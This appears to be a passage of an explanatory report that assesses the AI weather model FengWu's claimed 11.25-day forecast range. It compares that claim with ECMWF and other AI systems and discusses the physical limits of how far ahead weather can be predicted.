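Track scores usually cover only storms that have already formed. Forecasting a storm's formation, or genesis, is harder and matters more for warnings a week or more ahead. Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at the Observatory, examined genesis in the western North Pacific in 2024 and found that AI models generally did better than ECMWF's conventional model.

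Severe Typhoon Danas, which became a tropical storm on 5 July 2025, is an example from live use. On 30 June most models already predicted that a cyclone would form. Conventional models sent it across the western Pacific, while the AI models, including FengWu, generally took it into the South China Sea, which was closer to its actual track. The AI models then wrongly took it towards western Guangdong. A day later most of them predicted the right-angle turn towards Taiwan, and the conventional models began to catch up on 2 and 3 July. The Observatory chose this case because the AI models did well, so it illustrates the result for 2024 but can't show how often they give such early warning.

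Ho and colleagues' study also covers FengWu-GHR, the model probably behind the 11.25-day figure. The more realistic maps they found, mentioned earlier, are not evidence of a longer effective range, because blurred maps tend to score better. The higher anomaly correlations in their summary are for a different model, a fine-tuned version of Pangu-Weather with a finer grid, though FengWu-GHR's score may have improved too.

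### The rainstorms of 2025

Hong Kong issued its black rainstorm warning, for widespread rain of at least 70 mm in an hour, five times between late July and mid-August 2025, a record for one year. In the radio interview, He said AI forecasts had shown a rain band over coastal Guangdong about a week before the storms at the start of August. This gave the Observatory time to warn the public of thunderstorms and strong winds. The forecasts were less reliable about where the rain would fall, and He said AI couldn't yet accurately predict extreme downpours.

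RTHK's *AI 'predicts weather better than conventional ways'* (2025) covered the same interview, but its headline overstated the remarks by He, who had called AI forecasts of large-scale patterns as good as conventional ones, or slightly better. RTHK specified that "some AI models" had shown the rain band, and neither report identified FengWu as one of them. FengWu could have helped only indirectly, by forecasting the strength of the southwest monsoon and the position of disturbances higher in the atmosphere, which He said were important for heavy rain.

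Less than a week after the interview, an AI model did predict the extreme downpour of 14 August, when Hong Kong's airport recorded 114.3 mm of rain in an hour. *Black Rainstorm in Hong Kong on 14 August 2025* (2025) compares two global forecasts made the day before. ECMWF's conventional model predicted about 10 mm in three hours, while Pangu-Weather predicted more than 100 mm in six hours, with the right timing. Ho and colleagues similarly found that some AI models matched or beat ECMWF's conventional model on daily rainfall over Hong Kong in 2024, especially on wetter days.

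These successes don't extend to day 11. New thunderstorms repeatedly formed over a small patch of sea northwest of the airport and drifted across the city. A global model may predict the moist monsoon air that feeds such storms several days ahead, but its grid is too coarse to show where each one will form. For forecasts a few hours ahead, the Observatory relied on radar and on separate AI models that project the radar images forward in time.

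### Reports from 2026

Typhoon Dolphin struck eastern China in August 2026. AsiaOne quotes Sun Zhi, chief technology officer of Techwind, which develops FengWu's industrial applications, as saying that FengWu predicted the landfall five days ahead to within 30 km and 30 minutes.

FengWu's average error for five-day forecasts in 2024 was about 330 km. If errors follow a bell curve in every direction, fewer than one in a hundred of those forecasts would come within 30 km. Dolphin may have been an easy storm to predict, and FengWu makes several forecasts a day, so a company can pick the best one afterwards. Sun also acknowledged that AI models were still less accurate than conventional forecasts on storm intensity.

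In June, The Star reported that the Observatory and CMA had just installed a new AI model for predicting when typhoons will rapidly intensify. The model came from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology and is separate from FengWu, which the article mentions only as another Chinese weather model. Its developers reported that, in simulated forecasts for Atlantic storms from 2016 to 2020, it gave more correct warnings and fewer false alarms than the US National Hurricane Center. Wong Wai-kin of the Observatory said staff were still evaluating it with real-time data.

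The News International's *AI model flags possible cyclone near Hong Kong* (2026) reports that on 6 September a FengWu chart on the Earth Weather website showed a cyclone passing within 400 km of Hong Kong six days later. The Observatory hadn't issued a cyclone warning, which is normal that far ahead. Because the chart was public before the weather arrived, anyone could check it afterwards. A researcher who saved FengWu's live Z500 forecasts every day for a year could likewise measure its effective range without relying on the developers.

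## How the range compares with other forecasting systems

In April 2023 FengWu was probably the first AI model with a skilful range beyond 10 days for Z500 on a yearly global average. The mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had very probably passed 10 days by 2018, and ECMWF's single forecast had done so for one month in 2010. By late 2026 the published ranges of several AI systems exceeded 10 days. FengWu's 11.25 days was the longest, by one six-hour forecast step.

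### ECMWF's record and February 2010

In the early 1980s, ECMWF's Z500 forecasts fell to an ACC of 0.6 at around day 5. By 2010 they did not fall to that level until around day 8, a gain of about one day per decade, which ECMWF attributed to steady improvements in the model and in its use of observations. February 2010 was unusually predictable, and the monthly average ACC stayed above 0.6 throughout the ten-day forecast for the first time. On day 10 it was 0.67 for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

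ECMWF didn't run this forecast past day 10, so it plotted the month at 10 days and noted that the true figure would be higher. If the score fell from 0.67 at day 10 by 0.025 every six hours, the rate estimated earlier, it would stay above the threshold for skill until a little after day 10.5. A physics-based model therefore came close to FengWu's 10.75 days thirteen years before FengWu's launch, though only for one month and one hemisphere.

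A single month can reach a long range much more easily than a yearly average can. ECMWF's record begins in 1981, so February 2010 was the best of about 350 months. If the other eleven months of a year had ranges of 7.9 days, one month at 10.6 days would raise the yearly average only to about 8.1 days.

The choice of hemisphere also matters. February is winter in the north, when strong highs and lows give a good forecast a clear pattern to match. A global average for February includes the southern summer, and a global average for a whole year includes the summers of both hemispheres. FengWu's 10.75 days is apparently a whole-year global average, which makes it a bigger achievement than the 2010 record.

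ECMWF has since changed its headline measure. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, plot the lead time at which the ACC falls to 0.8, days before it falls to 0.6. They see no clear recent improvement on this measure, partly because variation between easy and difficult years hides it. Recent ranges for IFS-HRES at the 0.6 threshold come mainly from AI developers, who calculate them as a baseline for their own models.

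### Published ranges for Z500

The table below adds two sources to those already discussed. *FuXi Weather* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of FuXi that makes its own starting state from satellite data. *Preliminary Evaluation the Operational Application Effect of "Fengqing"* (Li, Gong and Cao, 2026) tests the single forecasts of CMA's Fengqing model.

| System | Range in days | Test period | Reference data | Forecast | Source |
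|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS-HRES | 8.5 | not given | not given | single | Bai and Zhang |
| IFS-HRES | 9.25 | 2018 | its own analyses | single | Chen and colleagues |
| IFS-HRES | 9.25 | July 2023 to June 2024 | its own analyses | single | Sun and colleagues |
| GraphCast | 9.25 | probably 2018 | probably ERA5 | single | Ling and colleagues |
| FengWu | 10.75 | probably 2018 | reanalysis | single | Bai and Zhang |
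| FuXi | 10.5 | 2018 | ERA5 | single | Chen and colleagues |
| ECMWF ensemble | about 10.5 (estimate) | 2018 | its own analyses | mean | derived from Chen and colleagues |
| FuXi Weather | 9.5 | July 2023 to June 2024 | ERA5 | single | Sun and colleagues |
| FengWu-GHR | 11 or 11.25 | not given | not given | single | Ling and colleagues; CUHK in Touch |
| Fengqing | more than 10 | 2024, China and surroundings | not given | single | Li and colleagues |
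| Fengqing ensemble | 11.0 | January 2025 to August 2026 | not given | mean | 赵 |

### Which figures can be compared

The safest comparisons are between two models in the same paper. FuXi's forecasts stayed skilful 1.25 days longer than those of IFS-HRES in 2018, and FuXi Weather's stayed skilful 0.25 days longer than those of IFS-HRES in 2023–24.

The FuXi Weather test also shows how much a forecast's range depends on its starting state. When Sun and colleagues left out the short earlier forecast that normally goes into an analysis and used the satellite data alone, the range for Z500 fell from 9.5 days to 8.25. That loss of 1.25 days is as large as FuXi's lead over IFS-HRES in 2018. FengWu starts from ECMWF's analyses, so some of its range comes from them.

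Both FuXi papers score the AI model against ERA5 and IFS-HRES against ECMWF's own analyses. The different references matter in the first days of a forecast, when errors are small, but hardly at all by day 10. If the two references differed by 5 m, switching between them would raise a typical error of 84 m by less than 0.2 m.

A change of reference therefore can't explain why Bai and Zhang give IFS-HRES 8.5 days when the FuXi teams give it 9.25. The FengWu team may have used a different climatology or test year. It may also have used an older figure for physics-based forecasts in general, since a gain of one day per decade from day 8 in 2010 leads to day 8.5 in 2015. CUHK in Touch uses another baseline, in which the best earlier systems were accurate for "about ten days". FengWu's improvement on the previous best could be anywhere from 0.75 to 2.75 days, depending on which baseline and which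 FengWu figure are used.

GraphCast's 9.25 days is also doubtful. *GraphCast* reports that the model's Z500 errors in 2018 were 7% to 14% lower than those of IFS-HRES, and that its ACC was higher at every lead time tested. If IFS-HRES stayed skilful for 9.25 days that year, GraphCast should have stayed skilful for longer. The developers also scored GraphCast only every 12 hours, so 9.25 days isn't one of their lead times. The number comes from the review that Bai Lei of the FengWu team co-wrote, and it may belong to the same set of scores as the 8.5 days for IFS-HRES. If so, the FengWu team's test was stricter than FuXi's, and FengWu's true lead over FuXi is more than the quarter of a day in the table.

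Other details are less favourable to FengWu, or at least make the order uncertain. Chen and colleagues started FuXi's forecasts at 00:00 and 12:00 UTC, when ERA5 contains observations from up to nine hours later. GraphCast's developers started theirs at 06:00 and 18:00 to limit this to three hours. The six extra hours of observations are very unlikely to add more than six hours of lead time, but the published gap between FuXi and FengWu is only six hours. If FengWu's developers also used 00:00 and 12:00, neither system has this advantage over the other.

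FuXi reached its range by a different method from FengWu's. Its developers trained three networks, for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15, and the last forecasts from each network are the input to the next. The third network had therefore made only two maps when FuXi reached day 10.5. Both results are more believable because two Chinese teams using different designs reached ranges within six hours of each other, although they used the same training data and probably the same test year.

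The Fengqing single forecast is hard to compare with the others. Li and colleagues scored it over China and its surroundings, and scores for a small region vary more from month to month than global ones. Regional differences can also be large. In central Africa, Sun and colleagues found that IFS-HRES forecasts of wind, temperature and pressure near the ground scored above 0.6 for only about two days, while FuXi Weather's did so for all ten. Part of that gap may be because the two were scored against different analyses in a place with few observations. Li and colleagues also say that Fengqing's forecast activity at longer lead times still needs to improve, so smoothing may have helped it get past day 10.

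### ECMWF's ensemble mean in 2018

Chen and colleagues compared FuXi with the mean of ECMWF's ensemble as well as with IFS-HRES. They didn't publish a range for the ensemble mean, but their results allow an estimate.

FuXi was ahead of the ensemble mean up to day 9 and slightly behind afterwards. The comparison covered four variables at 60 six-hour steps, and FuXi had the higher ACC in 163 of the 240 cases (67.92%). That averages about 41 steps per variable, so the two systems were roughly level on ACC just after day 10. FuXi's ACC for Z500 fell to 0.6 shortly after day 10.5. The ensemble mean must have been close to 0.6 at about the same time, so its range is about 10.5 days. The tally mixes Z500 with other variables, so this estimate could be off by one or two steps, but a range below 10 days would be surprising.

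ECMWF issued these ensemble forecasts live in 2018, almost five years before FengWu's launch. A physics-based system was therefore probably giving useful forecasts, by the 0.6 standard, past day 10 while AI weather models were still small experiments.

An ensemble mean has an advantage over a single forecast because averaging smooths it, but single AI forecasts tend to be smoothed too, so they share some of that advantage. In the comparison by Haiden and colleagues, two single AI forecasts, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, had ACCs for Z500 between those of the ensemble mean and the physics-based single forecast. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, found a similar pattern in how much forecasts for the same day change from one run to the next. AIFS forecasts of the temperature at 850 hPa changed about 20% less than those of the physics-based model,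 and up to day 5 they were nearly as steady as the ensemble mean.

Google's developers tested how much of GraphCast's lead over IFS-HRES came from smoothing. They blurred each system's forecasts by the amount that gave the smallest error, then compared them again. GraphCast did better on 88.0% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time, down from 90.3% before blurring, so most of its lead did not come from smoothing. The same test on FengWu would help to show how much of its accuracy comes from predicting the weather pattern and how much from smoothing.

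### AI forecasts in use in 2025 and 2026

AIFS is now the obvious system to compare with FengWu, because ECMWF runs it daily and scores it beside its physics-based model. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the single-forecast version became operational on 25 February 2025, and ECMWF trained it to minimise squared error, which tends to smooth forecasts at long lead times. An ensemble version followed on 1 July. Both versions use a grid of about 31 km, which is coarser than FengWu's.

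ECMWF describes the skill of AIFS mostly as a reduction in error. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS errors are 5% to 15% lower than those of the physics-based forecasts for most variables, out to 15 days. Haiden and colleagues estimate that AI models lead by about a third of a day in the northern hemisphere.

These figures give a rough range. If a physics-based forecast reaches an ACC of 0.6 at day 9.25, its squared error is 80% of climatology's. An AI forecast with a 10% lower RMSE would have a squared error of 65% of climatology's. Its ACC would be 0.68 if its weather is as active as the real weather, and 0.59 if it is smoothed by the ideal amount. With the decline of 0.02 per step used earlier for FengWu-GHR, the AI forecast would fall to 0.6 somewhere between day 9.25 and day 10.25. A lead of a third of a day over the physics-based forecast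 would put that point at about day 9.6.

The same method gave between 10.25 and 11.5 days for FengWu-GHR, based on its lead over IFS-HRES in 2022. FengWu-GHR could be better than AIFS, but the baseline also changed between the two comparisons. ECMWF introduced an upgrade in November 2024. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* describes it as the largest improvement in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. An AI model now needs a more accurate forecast to achieve the same percentage lead.

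Some early AI models have already lost their lead over ECMWF's physics-based model, IFS-HRES. Pangu-Weather beat IFS-HRES when Huawei presented it in 2022, but Haiden and colleagues find that IFS-HRES is now slightly ahead. They add that the gap between AI and physics-based models tends to shrink unless developers retrain the AI on recent analyses. The released FengWu and FengWu-GHR were both trained on analyses that end in 2021, so their lead over IFS-HRES has probably narrowed too. Their range in days has not necessarily fallen, because better analyses also give FengWu more accurate starting conditions.

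ECMWF's advisory committee of national weather services judged AIFS to be similar in performance to several other AI models. Haiden and colleagues compare AIFS with models including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora. If FengWu is a day ahead of this group, including it in the same comparison would quickly show that. The standard for comparison keeps changing, though, as ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model again in May 2026 and introduced a second version of AIFS.

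The most informative recent figure is the Fengqing ensemble's 11.0 days, measured over 20 months ending in August 2026. 赵 reports that some of the ensemble's probability scores beat those of ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles. The test period is slightly unbalanced because it includes January to August twice and September to December once. Like every other figure here, the 11.0 days comes from the system's own developers.

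### In what sense FengWu was first

The claim that FengWu was the first AI model to produce skilful single forecasts of Z500 beyond 10 days is fairly well supported. Xinhua reported in April 2023 that the model had pushed medium-range forecasts past that point. The published tests of its main predecessors were too short to show this, because Pangu-Weather's developers compared it with IFS-HRES over seven days and GraphCast's forecasts ended at day 10. FuXi passed 10 days that June.

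In the FuXi paper, Chen and colleagues do not credit FengWu with the record. They cite the FengWu paper for its replay buffer, but list extending forecasts beyond 10 days among the field's next goals. They may have doubted FengWu's result or written the passage before it appeared. Ling and colleagues, who include a FengWu developer, state explicitly in their review that FengWu was first, and no earlier AI result contradicts this.

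The Standard's headline claims more than this. It describes FengWu as an AI system but calls it the world's first to exceed 10 days, without limiting the comparison to AI models, single forecasts or Z500. ECMWF's ensemble mean is a counterexample for Z500. For two-metre temperature, even IFS-HRES reached 10 days in 2018, and its true range may have been longer because its forecasts stopped there. The headline also links "first" to 11.25 days, although the original FengWu had already passed 10 days, with a range of 10.75 days.

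At the end of 2026, FengWu-GHR's 11.25 days is still the longest range in the table. It is three maps longer than FuXi's range and one map longer than the Fengqing ensemble's. Fengqing's developers had the advantage of averaging many forecasts, but they tested on more recent weather and said which months they used. A different test year or climatology could put either system ahead of FengWu-GHR. FengWu-GHR is among the leading systems, but its developers would need to publish the test behind the 11.25-day figure to show that it is ahead of the others.

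## How far ahead weather can be predicted at all

Day-to-day weather outside the tropics is probably predictable for about two weeks at most, so a range of 11.25 days is physically possible. In the main simulation study of this limit, forecasts that started from nearly perfect data kept an ACC above 0.6 for 13 to 15 days. Some recent experiments with AI models point to a much longer limit, but these experiments are weak evidence about the atmosphere because the AI models tested so far don't reproduce the way tiny errors grow.

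### Why forecasts fail

Even a perfect model would eventually fail, because gaps in observations and instrument errors leave the exact starting state of the atmosphere unknown. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless. Lynch (2010), in *Weather and climate forecasting*, gives this error growth as the reason that weather centres run ensembles.

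Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three stages in the growth of a tiny error. In the first stage, it grows fastest in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain, where two forecasts that started almost identical have completely different clouds after 6 to 12 hours. Air flowing out of the storms and waves in the surrounding air then spread the differences over a wider area. In the last stage, the errors grow in the large highs and lows until even the largest patterns no longer match. Today's forecasts begin in this last stage because their starting states already contain sizeable errors in the large-scale pattern.

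### The argument for two weeks

The two-week limit on weather prediction was proposed before the theory usually used to explain it. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

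If errors always doubled in five days, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by another five days, without limit. But the early models represented only large weather systems. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) explains that a doubling time measured on large scales is only an upper limit for smaller scales, where errors can double much faster.

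In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to show how this could create a real limit. According to Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, the result depends on how the wind's energy is divided among features of different sizes. Suppose the energy at wavenumber $k$, the number of waves that fit around the globe, is proportional to $k^{-p}$. The time that an error needs to spread to features twice as large is then roughly proportional to

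$$k^{-(3-p)/2}$$

For $p=5/3$, each halving of the size multiplies this time by $2^{-2/3}$, or 0.63. If errors take five days to spread from features of 2,500 km to features of 5,000 km, they take only 3.1 days to spread from 1,250 km to 2,500 km, and 2.0 days for the step before that. The total time stays finite however small the first error is:

$$5\,(1+0.63+0.63^2+\dots)=\frac{5}{1-0.63}\approx 13.5\ \text{days}$$

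The five-day figure is only an illustration, but the sum shows why finer observations bring smaller and smaller gains. In this example, removing every error in features larger than 10 km, rather than only those larger than 20 km, would extend the forecast by three hours.

If $p$ were 3 or more, the steps would not get shorter at small sizes and there would be no limit. Selz and Craig put $p$ in the real atmosphere near 3 for features larger than about 400 km and near 5/3 for smaller ones. The steps below 400 km therefore keep getting shorter, and the total is finite.

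Lorenz's model was too simple to give a reliable limit in days. Vonich and Hakim cite recent papers that criticise it for omitting friction and the process by which temperature contrasts supply energy to mid-latitude storms. Lorenz acknowledged this weakness in 1996. Later estimates come from full weather models.

### What a smaller starting error buys

Errors in current forecasts double in about a day, according to Selz and Craig, who measure error as the squared difference in wind between forecasts. Halving the initial wind error cuts this measure to a quarter, so it needs two doublings, or about two days, to return to its old level. A forecast that now reaches a certain error on day 10 would then reach it on about day 12.

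Zhang and colleagues tested how far this gain can go. They used ECMWF's 9 km model and assumed it was perfect, to isolate the effect of starting errors. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates: 24 to 26 December 2015 and 24 to 26 June 2016. The differences between the ten starting states matched ECMWF's estimate of its real uncertainty. They then repeated the runs with those differences cut to a tenth.

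| | Realistic starting errors | One tenth of those errors |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts differ as much as unrelated weather | days 10 to 12 | days 14 to 15 |
| ACC for Z500 falls to 0.6 | about day 10 | days 13 to 15 |

The tenfold improvement therefore bought three to five days. Simple doubling would have given 6.6, since the squared error fell by a factor of 100. Zhang and colleagues explain the shortfall with an equation for the squared error $\varepsilon$, scaled so that 1 means two forecasts are no more alike than unrelated weather:

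$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}=(a\varepsilon+b)(1-\varepsilon)$$

The term $a\varepsilon$ represents the ordinary doubling of errors, and the factor $(1-\varepsilon)$ stops the growth once the forecasts are unrelated. The constant $b$ represents errors that spread to larger scales from small features such as thunderstorms, so the error grows even when it starts at zero.

The table below uses a starting value of $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a doubling time of one day. We chose $b=0.0005$ per day so that a tenfold improvement gives a gain similar to the one in the study.

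| Starting error compared with today's | Days gained by doubling alone | Days gained with $b$ included |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 13.3 | 3.9 |
| none | no limit | 3.9 |

Almost all of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold cut in the starting error. Zhang and colleagues' own estimates for smaller cuts are slightly higher, at one day for a 20% cut and two days for a 50% cut.

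The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. In their experiment, features smaller than 200 km became unpredictable in less than three days, those under 400 km in less than five, and those under 1,000 km in less than ten. Even the larger patterns had diverged by day 15. One forecast from 24 December 2015, with a tiny change to its starting state, predicted extreme cold over most of the United States and mild weather in northern Europe, but the cold actually occurred in northern Europe.

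The study covered only six start dates in two short periods, and its result depends on the model being realistic. A US model on a 3 km grid had similar error growth, but the researchers could do only one pair of ten-day runs with it. Žagar and Szunyogh raised concerns about the study in a published comment. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) describes five days as the most that forecasts could gain. Other physics-based experiments have given somewhat later limits. Vonich and Hakim cite one series in which errors levelled off at 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

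### AI models and the butterfly effect

AI models take little computing power to run, so researchers have begun to use them to study predictability. This only works if errors grow in the models as they do in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig tested six AI models by starting forecasts from conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual amount. In their physics-based reference model, the squared wind differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. None of the AI models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way.

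Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast early growth in error. In these models, each reduction in the starting error added the same number of days to the forecast, as if there were no limit to how far ahead weather could be predicted. GraphCast and some others did show fast growth, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. In two models, the noise disappeared when they ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. The physics-based model had a limit of 12 to 13 days, under a stricter definition than an ACC of 0.6.

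FengWu wasn't tested, but it probably behaves like the models that were, because Selz and Craig found that a model's design and size made little difference. They suspect the behaviour comes from the training data, which contain errors about a thousand times larger than the starting differences in the test. A network can't learn how a tiny error grows from data that contain large errors throughout. They see no sign that this harms everyday forecasts, whose starting errors are also large.

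Newer AI ensembles reproduce only part of the missing behaviour. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that in four of them errors did spread to larger scales over five days, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors. The second finding rests mainly on one model, NeuralGCM, because the small-scale differences in the other three were already as large as they could get at the start, which left no early growth to observe. Both studies tested early growth from a single start date, 26 June 2021.

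Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the gap in AI models' physics helps explain their accuracy. Training data such as ERA5 leave out small, fast features, so an AI model can learn their average effect on the large-scale weather without learning the errors they create. In a simplified mathematical system with large and small features, networks trained on complete data reproduced the fast error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

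The researchers also ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which use time steps of different lengths. The range for Z500 was 9.3 days with 24-hour steps and only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, although error growth was more like that of a physics-based model with the shorter steps. The number of steps may explain part of this drop, because the one-hour version has to run 48 times to reach day 2. Pangu-Weather's developers intended that version only to fill the gaps between longer steps.

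They also trained a network to predict past weather from today's. It kept an ACC above 0.6 for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards for the matching forecast model. A physics-based model breaks down when it runs backwards, because friction and mixing, which smooth out differences in forward time, amplify them in reverse. An AI model can therefore be skilful without following the physics that limits how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted.

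### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim made GraphCast's forecasts useful for almost a month. They ran a forecast for a past date, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, repeating this hundreds of times for each forecast. For 732 forecasts, two from each day of 2020, the average squared error on day 10 fell by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted to fit the weather out to day 32, the ACC for Z500 stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. The adjusted forecasts stayed about as active as the real weather for most variables, so smoothing doesn't explain the gain.

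A forecaster couldn't have made these adjustments, because they require knowing the next two to four weeks of weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and present the result as proof that such starting states exist. They think it suggests that small errors affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz's theory implies. If so, the absence of fast error growth in AI models may be realistic. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers the related explanation that the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, while some slow, large patterns stay predictable for longer.

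There are good reasons to doubt that the atmosphere is this predictable. Some of the adjustments corrected GraphCast's own faults instead of errors in the starting data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the squared error on day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, so the comparison is somewhat uneven, but most of the gain did not carry over.

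Chaos also makes this kind of fitting easier, because a small change at the start can have a large effect three weeks later. A computer given the actual outcome can therefore use small changes to steer the forecast towards it. For windows longer than 14 days, these changes had to be so precise that 32-bit numbers were too coarse and the researchers had to use 64-bit ones. A 32-bit number can already give the height of the 500 hPa surface to within a millimetre, far more precisely than any weather balloon can measure it. Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are still the more reliable guide to the limit.

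### FengWu's errors and its physics

FengWu's small forecast errors don't show that the weather it predicts develops as real weather does. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* tests whether it does, using the winter circulation around the Arctic. The paper measures the circulation's strength between about 16 and 20 km up, with an index scaled by the strength's normal variation.

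They began with 772 winter dates on which the circulation was close to normal. In ERA5, they searched for earlier conditions, such as unusual wave activity during the previous week, that predicted how the circulation would change over the next ten days. They found 672 relationships that held across different winters. For each one, they ran the AI models from the same dates and checked whether the average change matched ERA5. The table shows average errors for days 6 to 10.

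| Model | Temperature error (°C) | West–east wind error (m/s) | Circulation error, all relationships | Circulation error, strong weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 1.76 | 4.49 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| GraphCast | 2.29 | 5.73 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Pangu-Weather | 2.17 | 5.49 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

FengWu matched the circulation best of the three for the first three days, but worst by day 10. Its errors were largest when the circulation weakened strongly, which could be another effect of smoothing.

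Some of the error may arise because FengWu's input is only two atmospheric states six hours apart, while the predictors covered up to 30 days of past weather. The relationships are also statistical, so they don't identify physical causes. But most of the test winters were in FengWu's training data, which should have made the test easier. The results don't contradict FengWu's long forecast range for Z500, but they are a reason not to use FengWu to estimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

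### Skill beyond two weeks

Forecasts for three to six weeks ahead can still be useful because they predict averages and odds instead of the weather on a particular day. Conditions that change slowly, such as sea temperature and soil moisture, make some kinds of weather more likely for weeks at a time. Chance variation hides most of their effect on any one day, but much of that variation cancels out in an average.

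Suppose a slow influence accounts for 10% of the variance in daily temperature, and a model predicts that part perfectly and nothing else. The correlation between its forecasts and daily temperature is √0.1, or 0.32. If a two-week average contains the equivalent of four independent samples of the chance variation, the variance of the chance variation falls from 0.9 to 0.225. The correlation for the two-week average is then √(0.1/0.325), or 0.55, although the model still can't predict any single day well. The same information could be expressed as odds, for example a 45% chance of an unusually warm fortnight instead of the normal 33%.

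FengWu-W2S, the 42-day version of FengWu, makes forecasts of this kind with an ensemble on a coarser grid of 1.4°. Ling and colleagues report that it did best on the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large area of tropical cloud and rain that moves slowly east from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. The correlation stayed above 0.5 for 37 days, compared with 32 for ECMWF's system. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects winters in Europe and eastern North America, FengWu-W2S reached 20 days, about the same as ECMWF. Its range rose to 28 days when the researchers measured anomalies from the observed climatology instead of the model's own.

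The model did less well for local weather. In weeks 3 and 4, it correctly predicted whether temperatures would be above or below normal in most regions. By weeks 5 and 6, its temperature odds over land were generally worse than the climatological odds, though it kept some skill over tropical oceans. Global warming may also have raised its temperature scores, because the test years, 2017 to 2021, came after the 2002 to 2016 period that defined normal conditions.

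The 37-day figure is not comparable with FengWu's 11.25 days because it is for one slow tropical pattern, uses a lower threshold of 0.5, and comes from an ensemble. A model can predict that pattern with skill at 37 days without making useful daily weather maps past day 12.

### Better models or better observations

The limit of 13 to 15 days in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is about two to four days beyond FengWu's probable range for Z500, measured with the same variable and threshold. Better models alone could probably close less than one day of that gap, and closing the rest would require a more accurate starting state.

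This estimate comes from the experiment's ordinary runs, in which the forecast score of a perfect model with realistic starting errors fell to 0.6 at about day 10. IFS-HRES reached 9.25 days in 2018, so removing all of its model errors would have added only about 0.75 days. Reducing the starting errors tenfold would have added another three to five days.

FengWu's claimed range is already longer than the perfect model's 10 days, probably in part because its maps are smoother. Averaging ECMWF's ensemble, which also smooths the maps, added an estimated 1.25 days in 2018 and gave a two-day advantage over a single member in 2023–24. A similar gain would extend a perfect model's range to between 11.25 and 12 days. An AI model with a range of 11.25 days could therefore gain at most about 0.75 days without better starting data. ECMWF's analyses have improved since 2016, which may allow slightly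 more. Smoothing would also move the final limit past 13 to 15 days, so the total gap may be somewhat larger than two to four days.

By Zhang and colleagues' figures, halving the error in FengWu's starting conditions would extend its range from 11.25 days to about 13.25. Zhang said in Penn State's announcement of the study that progress would require better observations, better ways to combine them, and better models. As long as FengWu starts from ECMWF's analysis, most of its future gains in range will depend on ECMWF and the observing network.
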